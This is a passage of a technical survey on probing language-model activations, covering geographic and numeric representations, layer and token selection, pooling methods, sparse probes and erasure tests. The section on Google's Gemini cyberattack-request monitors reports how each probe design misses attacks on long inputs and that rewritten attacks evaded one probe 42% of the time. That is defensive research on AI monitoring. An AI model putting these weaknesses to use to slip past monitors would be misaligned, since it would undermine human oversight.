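Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well country labels alone would predict a place's coordinates. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for the probe on the 7B model. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with the true values at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised R² to 0.93 and 0.94. The result for dates was similar, because centuries account for nearly all the variation in a dataset that spans almost 3,000 years.

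These within-country correlations probably understate what the activations contain. An ordinary probe mainly fits differences between countries, because they account for most of the error it can remove. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain some information about position within countries, though it could consist of labels for provinces or regions.

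Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the training data, and the probes for every representation did worse than always guessing the average. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its training range. The failure shows that the probes don't extrapolate, but the representations could still contain a layout whose coordinates differ from latitude and longitude.

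### Word associations

Places in one region share languages, food, weather and institutions, so their names occur near similar words. In 2015, Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries from word vectors, which record little besides which words occur near each other. Barenholtz did the same for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, representing each name by the average of its words' fixed vectors. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The vectors of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors of western places were closer to those of names such as "ucla".

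An average of word vectors can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also used vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represent one specific place or person. These vectors raised R² to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for the 7B model on the same items. Their median error for places was still much larger, at about 2,450 km compared with the model's 760 km. The comparison favors the fixed vectors because they were given each name's correct identity, which a language model must infer. Even so, associations with the right place or person are enough to achieve most of the model's R². Barenholtz concludes that decoding can't establish that language models have a map, but doesn't claim that they lack one.

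Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain why associations should produce a map at all. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they assume that how often two words occur together depends, apart from how common each is, only on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors trained on such statistics vary as waves along the coordinate, with long waves for broad position and shorter ones for detail. A linear probe can approximate the coordinate by adding these waves together, and each extra wave makes the approximation more precise. When they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the months still formed a circle in the vectors, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

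If this theory is right, the statistics of text already contain a rough map, so explanations based on statistics and on a map don't exclude each other. It is still unclear whether language models add to that map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they can learn more than associations between text and coordinates. Its experiments compared models fine-tuned on place descriptions paired with exact coordinates to models that received a latent spatial representation instead. In later layers, nonlinear probes often recovered locations better from the second group. This result counts against the idea that a model merely memorizes coordinates next to names. It has little bearing on Barenholtz's explanation, which relies on the vocabulary around a name and needs no written coordinates.

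### Whether the network uses the map

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in the 7B model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film and book had appeared. For places, they only switched neurons off and didn't move a place to another position on the map. Switching off one neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences about the continent's oldest cities or tallest volcanoes.

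Chen and colleagues edited activations in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they shifted the activation for Tokyo to move the probe's prediction toward Buenos Aires, a classifier trained on the last layer gave higher scores to South American countries. But the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer, and the classifier was itself a kind of probe. In a second experiment, the model itself had to name a city's country. Shifting activations toward the correct coordinates raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while shifting them away reduced it almost to zero. Chen and colleagues take the large drop as evidence that the model uses the location information. However, an edit that increases a probe's error has no natural stopping point and can push activations far outside their normal range, where a model may fail for other reasons.

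The interventions on dates are more convincing. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used a form of regression to find the few directions in a model's activations most closely related to its answers. They then added different amounts of one direction to the activations. Without edits, Llama 2 13B correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but as the edits grew, it gave later years, such as 1929 and 1957. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between edit size and stated birth year was 0.84. The correlation for longitude was only 0.55.

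The edits also affected properties they didn't target. Edits along the birth-year direction shifted death years, with a correlation of 0.68. That may be reasonable because the two are related, but the average correlation with properties other than the target was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the target. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions encode a general scale from small to large, which the model interprets according to the question. The edits therefore show that the model uses the directions, but not that each direction encodes only time or only location.

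Two later studies concern spatial tasks rather than memorized geography. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that linear probes decoded task-relevant spatial variables with an R² of at most 0.40. Swapping activations between inputs changed the models' outputs, so the information had some effect, but the paper describes it as fragile, specific to each task and weakly integrated into decisions. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for altering the activations and using the model as the decoder, because any feature found this way necessarily affects the model's behavior.

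### Magnitude and the last digit

A probe for numbers can have a high R² and still make errors that matter. If a probe for the integers from 0 to 99 is always off by exactly one, it gets the last digit wrong every time. Its R² is still 1 − 1/833.25, or 0.999, because the variance of these integers is 833.25.

The number 19 is closer in magnitude to 20 than to 29, but it shares its last digit with 29. A direction that encodes magnitude accurately puts 19 and 20 almost at the same point, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. This hardly matters when comparing 20 with 90, but it makes exact addition give the wrong answer.

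Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected from the errors of Llama 3 8B that the model handles digits separately. When it added several numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. They therefore trained a probe for each digit t to predict a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

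Consecutive digits are 36° apart on a circle. The 9 in 19 and 29 lies at 324°, or about (0.81, −0.59), and the 0 in 20 lies at 0°, or (1, 0). The probe computes two weighted sums of the activation, converts them to an angle and divides by 36° to get the digit.

On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these base-10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for most other bases got no more than about 20% of numbers right. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, though it could still have estimated the number's size well. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, but Llama has a separate token for every number up to 999, so tokenization doesn't explain Llama's result.

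To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 without carrying. Moving the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. A similar edit along a linear magnitude direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model therefore uses the digit circles to some extent, but it probably also stores the number in another form or had passed on some of the information before the edit.

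### Helices in addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined magnitude and circles in one formula. They reversed the direction of an ordinary probe and predicted the activation from the number a:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C turns these nine functions into an activation. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, hence the name "generalized helix" for the whole structure. The circle with T = 10 separates 19 from 20, while the line and the circle with T = 100 help separate 19 from 29.

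They then tested whether the helix contains the information needed for addition. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Using the real activation instead raised it by 8.34, using the activation's nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

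Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotation, as on a clock face. On the circle with T = 10, 29 and 19 are both at 324°, so adding them would give 648°. This is one full turn plus 288°, the position of 8, the last digit of 48. On the circle with T = 100, where each unit is 3.6°, the angles add up to 172.8°, the position of 48. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

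The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for this procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its presence doesn't show how a model computed the sum. The helix also explains less outside addition and subtraction. For multiplying by 1.5, it restored 5.16 of the correct answer's score, while the nine main directions restored 6.65, so the model probably uses additional structure for that task.

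Wave-like number codes are common but not universal. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that probes built around sine waves work across layers and models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that numbers can be decoded almost perfectly from the input embeddings of several models, but that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern. Since Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts waves from word statistics alone, accurate decoding doesn't show that models use the waves for arithmetic. The second study also found that imprecise embeddings accounted for some arithmetic errors, and that moving these embeddings closer to the model's own wave pattern improved its accuracy.

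## Choosing layers, tokens, pooling and neurons

A transformer with 32 layers computes 32,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, and a researcher has to choose which ones the probe will read. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, read each place name at its last token, 60% of the way through the network. Other probes combine many tokens or use only a few entries of each activation. Researchers usually try many options and keep the best, which exaggerates the final score unless they test the chosen probe on data they didn't use to choose it.

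### Layer sweeps

In a layer sweep, a researcher trains the same kind of probe on each layer, with the same examples and labels, and compares the scores. In current language models, the best layer tends to lie between the middle of the network and about four-fifths of the way through. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tested probes for safety-related properties, such as whether a statement is false or a request harmful. In seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the best layer was at 64% to 80% of the depth. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best depth for text classification was about 70% in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. A plausible reason is that the last layers have to turn the activation into scores for the next token, and information that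 doesn't help with this may become harder to read.

Scores don't always rise to a single peak. In tests of meaning such as text classification and retrieval, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores rose up to the middle layers, dropped, and recovered near the top. The best depth also differs between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed eight models for signs of exposure to text containing hidden malicious instructions. The range of good layers was broad in some models and narrow in others.

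A probe can also read from several places within a layer. Most probes use the residual stream, the running sum to which each part of a layer adds its output. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight places per layer, including the outputs of the attention heads and of the normalization steps. For language models, they recommend the output of the second normalization step at 60% of the model's depth. Picking the best place for each dataset improved on the last layer's residual stream, and this fixed choice achieved 86% of that improvement on average. The 86% may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose this place after seeing which ones did well in the same experiments.

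A probe can also read all the layers at once. Edge probing learned a weight for each layer, and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) does something similar, combining first the tokens within each layer and then the layers. This makes the probe larger. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei's linear probe for one layer had 3,584 weights, and a probe that read every layer had 100,352. The smaller probe, which read only the last token, needed fewer labels to get close to its best score, but the larger probe overtook it when there were many labels.

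### Why the best of 160 probes looks too good

A sweep over 32 layers and 5 token positions produces 160 probes. Suppose they all have a true accuracy of 70% and the researcher tests them on 200 examples. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 160 scores would on average be about 2.7 standard errors too high, at 79%. The best probe would appear to be nine points better than the average probe, although all are equally good.

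The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because probes on neighboring layers make similar mistakes. If the sweep amounted to only 20 independent probes, the best score would average 76%. More test data also reduces the inflation. With 5,000 test examples, the best of 160 independent probes would average about 72%.

Odonnat and colleagues picked the best places to probe by test accuracy, but they call the resulting gains "oracle" gains and treat them as upper bounds. To report what a probe can achieve on new data, a researcher should choose the layer on validation data and test the chosen probe once. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the difference for networks trained on brain-wave recordings. Across 36 combinations of network and dataset, choosing the layer on validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine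 combinations, a middle layer seemed better than the network's output only when the layer was chosen on test data. A middle layer kept a real advantage in 11. In the combination with the largest advantage, 0.202, a network with random weights produced a similar curve, so that advantage came from the architecture.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, followed the stricter procedure. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using activations from before it started to answer. They tried every layer and several token positions, kept the combination with the best validation score and tested it once. These are some of the AUROC values for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose reasoning effort the user can set:

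| Problems | Reasoning effort | Validation | Test | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High | 0.850 | 0.860 | 5,000 |
| AMC | High | 0.757 | 0.691 | 2,975 |
| GSM8K | Medium | 0.921 | 0.629 | 1,319 |
| AIME | High | 0.761 | 0.286 | 30 |

The validation score was a good guide to the test score only for MATH. The AIME result is weak evidence, because at high effort the model fails on only one or two of 30 such problems, and the AUROC depends entirely on how the probe ranks those failures. The drop for GSM8K is too large for selection alone to explain, since both datasets contained more than 1,000 problems. The validation and test problems probably differed in some other way. Reporting only the validation scores would have given a false impression.

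Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to choose layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did the same with a 32-layer model and took the earliest of the best layers. Both papers chose the layer using only training data, so the choice couldn't inflate the scores on the evaluation datasets.

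*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples, each with an activation of 8,192 entries. A linear probe can fit any labeling of so few points, as Cover's theorem implies. The study therefore used nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the weight penalty and an outer round scores the result on unseen examples. It also shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and repeated the entire procedure each time, to see what scores arise from meaningless labels. A researcher who reports only the best layer needs to repeat the whole sweep across layers on each set of shuffled labels, then compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffled sweep.

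None of this helps if the validation data aren't independent of the training data. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. The probe then tended to give the test text the label of its training counterpart, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. When both texts of each pair were on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

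### Which token to read

In a language model that generates text, each token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, so probes for a property of the whole text usually use it.

For chat models, the last tokens of a prompt are often fixed markers that software adds after the user's message, such as one that ends the user's turn and one that opens the model's. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched these positions for the best one to probe. Control tasks help to explain the advantage of using them. Every prompt has the same token at a given marker position, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the token, and any difference between activations must come from the earlier text. The best position varied by model. For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, the final token was best on all four sets of problems, while for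 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token four places earlier was best on three of the four.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the exact answer tokens, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". Probes detected errors better at these tokens than at other common positions, such as the last token. To use them, a person or program must first locate the answer within the text. A probe on the answer can also only detect an error after the model has generated it, whereas a probe on the prompt can predict one in advance.

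Mistakes in preparing the text can matter as much as the choice of position. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice for a Mistral model. With the extra marker, the probe's AUROC was 0.534, barely above chance. Removing it changed both the AUROC and the layer the sweep selected.

### Four ways to pool

A property may also show up at an unknown place in a long text, such as one harmful request in a long conversation. The probe then has to pool, or combine, information from all n tokens. If hⱼ is the activation of token j and sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b is its score, the common methods are:

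- **Mean:** (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- **Maximum:** the largest sⱼ
- **Moving average:** eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) eⱼ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0. The final score is the largest eⱼ.
- **Attention probe:** Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ). The vector v scores each token, the vector q determines how much weight it gets, and the probe learns both.

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text reveals a harmful request and scores 10, while all the others score 0. The mean score is 0.01, and a threshold low enough to catch the request would also flag many harmless texts. The maximum score is 10, however long the text is.

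But with the maximum, a single accidental high score can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm over n tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This is 0.1% for 10 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. A moving average reduces the problem by giving less weight to isolated scores. With α = 0.5, a single token with a score of 10 raises the average from 0 to 5, while three in a row raise it to 8.75.

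An attention probe can learn to ignore uninformative tokens, but only in texts up to a certain length. If the score q·h is 7 higher for the one informative token than for the others, that token gets e⁷, or about 1,097, times the weight of any other token. This is 99% of the total weight in a text of 10 tokens, 52% in a text of 1,000 and 0.1% in a text of a million.

Some researchers pool the tokens' activations before applying the probe, instead of pooling the probe's scores afterward. With a linear probe, averaging gives the same result either way, but taking the maximum can give different results. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each entry separately, which can produce a vector that no token had. For example, if two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe adds the entries, each token scores 3, but the pooled vector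 (3, 3) scores 6. In that study, the last token worked best for recognizing environmental topics in company-related text, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

A probe also needs to be trained on the kind of input it will score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token and then applied them to every token. Taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. Taking the mean was slightly better for sentiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The maximum might still work well with directions fitted on all the tokens, which the study didn't test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes trained on last tokens, on averages and on all tokens separately, and chose averages.

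### Short and long inputs at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of pooling. The Google DeepMind team wanted monitors that could detect requests for help with cyberattacks using little compute. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples with no long inputs. The test data included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a short request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

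They also designed new ways to pool. Each of their probes first passes every activation through a small nonlinear network. A MultiMax probe then scores every token with several vectors and adds up the highest score from each vector. The probe they selected for further study, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score. This means at most nine other tokens can dilute the signal from an informative one, however long the input is. They found further designs with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs.

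The table shows error rates in percent. False alarms are harmless inputs that the monitor flagged, and misses are attacks that it didn't flag. The last column is a weighted average over nine test datasets, including several not shown.

| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
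| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

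The results on long inputs are consistent with how each probe pools tokens. The mean missed almost every attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. (The paper's text says that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but its table shows the opposite.) The moving average and MultiMax, which both take a maximum over the whole text, caught nearly all attacks but raised many false alarms. Only the windowed probe and the AlphaEvolve design kept both misses and false alarms low without long training examples. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

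How probes compare with language models depends on how much each type of error counts. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity a weight of 2. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower errors than any probe trained only on short inputs, although they write at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models. Earlier in the project, when they gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the rolling attention probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. They raised the weight to 5 because the lower one led to very high rates of missed attacks.

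The main argument for probes is their low cost. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model about every input. The two can also be combined in a cascade. The system treats inputs with probe scores below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as harmful, and asks the language model only about the rest. With Flash as the language model, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report in the main text that 8% of inputs reached Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%.

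The probes' random starting weights mattered less than the pooling method. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. A typical probe of the best kind had an error 3.9 points lower than a typical linear probe with mean pooling. The three best kinds were statistically indistinguishable, so the study supports using windows and maxima in general more than any particular design.

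These designs are also mainly meant to handle long inputs. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, an ordinary attention probe on a Gemma model had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above the rolling attention probe's 0.979. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a related design called SWiM, which averages the scores within each window, then takes a weighted average across windows. High-scoring windows count more, but no single window decides the result.

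### Reading only a few neurons

The activation at a given layer and token has thousands of entries, often called neurons. A sparse probe may use only k of them. Training minimizes the usual loss while allowing at most k nonzero entries in w. If a probe with k = 1 does almost as well as one that uses the whole activation, a single neuron carries most of the decodable information.

Trying every set of neurons is impossible, since there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 neurons from 4,096. Researchers therefore rank the neurons and train a probe on the best k. There are several ways to rank them:

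- **Weights of a regularized probe.** The researcher trains a linear probe on all neurons with a penalty on Σ|wᵢ|, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and ranks the neurons by |wᵢ|. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe may use only one, and the other looks irrelevant.
- **Difference of class means.** The researcher ranks each neuron by the gap between its average value for yes-examples and its average for no-examples. This needs no training, but it favors neurons with large values. A neuron whose averages are 10 and 12 ranks above one whose averages are 0 and 1, even if the first varies by 10 within each class and the second by only 0.1.
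- **Gaussian dimension selection.** Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, fit a multivariate normal distribution to the activations of each class. To evaluate a subset of neurons, they only have to delete the other neurons' entries from the means and covariances, so they don't need to train a new probe. They start with the most informative neuron and keep adding the one that helps most in combination with those already chosen.

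Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied their method to grammatical properties in 36 languages. A few neurons were enough to predict most properties reliably, and fastText word vectors required fewer than BERT did.

Neurons rarely correspond to features one to one, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart:

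f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only f₁ is active, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies the right feature. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each signal is half as strong. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. A single neuron can also mislead, because the first neuron's value changes with all three features and is the same for f₂ as for f₃.

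Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for superposition in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They probed for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied k, the number of neurons each probe could use. In early layers, many features required a combination of neurons. Neurons that responded to a phrase such as "social security" also responded to unrelated phrases, but several of these neurons together identified the phrase well. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one feature of the context, such as whether the text was in French. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every feature.

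A high score for one neuron does not establish that the neuron is dedicated to the probed feature, because it may also respond to things absent from the probing dataset. Choosing the best of thousands of neurons also creates the same selection bias as choosing the best layer, so the neurons must be ranked without using the test data.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) also object to the common practice of judging a neuron ranking by the accuracy of a probe trained on its top neurons. This accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe, so a good probe with a poor ranking can beat a poor probe with a good ranking. To separate the two, they paired each ranking with different probes. They showed, too, that the neurons most useful to a probe aren't necessarily the ones the network uses.

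### Sparse autoencoder features

If superposition spreads features over many neurons, it may help to separate them before probing. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It is a small network that turns an activation h into a much longer vector z and then reconstructs h from it:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁), h ≈ W₂z + b₂

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry, called a feature, stands for one direction in the activation space, and researchers hope it represents a recognizable concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b with 16,384 features, about 408 of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by the difference of class means and trained a linear probe on the top 1,024.

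The autoencoder, like another layer of the network, can't add information, but it can make information easier for a small probe to use. This should help most when labels are scarce, because a probe that needs only a few features has less to learn.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with simple baselines, such as logistic regression on the original activations, on more than 100 datasets. The tests included conditions that should favor sparse features: few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels and test data that differed from the training data. The sparse feature probes did better on some datasets but didn't consistently outperform the baselines. Saurez and colleagues cite this as part of the evidence that plain linear probes work well. Adding features didn't help on Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam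 task, where an autoencoder with about 262,000 features did worse than the one with 16,384.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) was more favorable, finding that probes on sparse autoencoder features outperformed probes on raw activations when little computing power was available for monitoring. Some of its probes took the maximum of each feature over all tokens, so part of the advantage could come from pooling. The evidence so far doesn't justify expecting higher accuracy from sparse features, but inspecting the texts that activate each feature may still help researchers understand what a probe has learned.

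## Removing probed information to test whether a model uses it

A network can encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs from a standard dataset for this task in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

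Probes predicted tense almost equally well from models trained only on past-tense sentences and models trained on mixed tenses. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The control isn't perfect, because the rules that identified tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense training data.

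Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both accuracies fell to about 63%, still above chance. In another test, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, and probes could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Because probes can detect a property that the task doesn't require, researchers test whether a network uses a property by removing it and checking whether the output changes.

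### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method of removal called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. From every activation h, subtract the part that lies along the probe's weights w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat, until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class.

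The second step moves each activation h to the nearest vector in the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is 0. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and w·w is 1, so the step subtracts 2w from h, giving (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this vector with w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After this step the dot product is 0 for every activation, so the probe gives the same output for all of them.

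One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find another direction that predicts the property. If the property has k classes, the probe has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to the vectors of words with strongly male or female associations. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A property that INLP hides from linear probes may therefore still be detectable by other methods.

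### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the 768-dimensional activations in the last of BERT's 12 layers, then passed the result to the final step, which chooses a word. As a control, they also tried removing the same number of random directions, since any large edit can lower accuracy. In a second control, they gave the erased labels back as extra input and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of those labels is enough to explain the drop.

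BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, so it was right about 94% of the time before any erasure. All accuracies in the table are in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
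| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing information about 12 coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes could predict those boundaries with over 83% accuracy.

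The result for dependency labels is weak evidence about whether the model uses them. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property (the rank correlation was about 0.09). This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties, and with so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The size of the loss also depends on how many directions INLP removed. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they are a clear case of information that probes can read but the final step doesn't need.

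The researchers repeated the experiment with the predicted word hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy was 57.0% before erasure, 33.3% after coarse part-of-speech information was removed, and 54.6% after random removal. The loss was greatest for words in small grammatical classes. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. After the erasure, BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, predicting "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". This pattern would be expected if BERT had lost part-of-speech information, and it is better evidence than the overall drop that BERT uses that information.

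### Erasing a property from earlier layers

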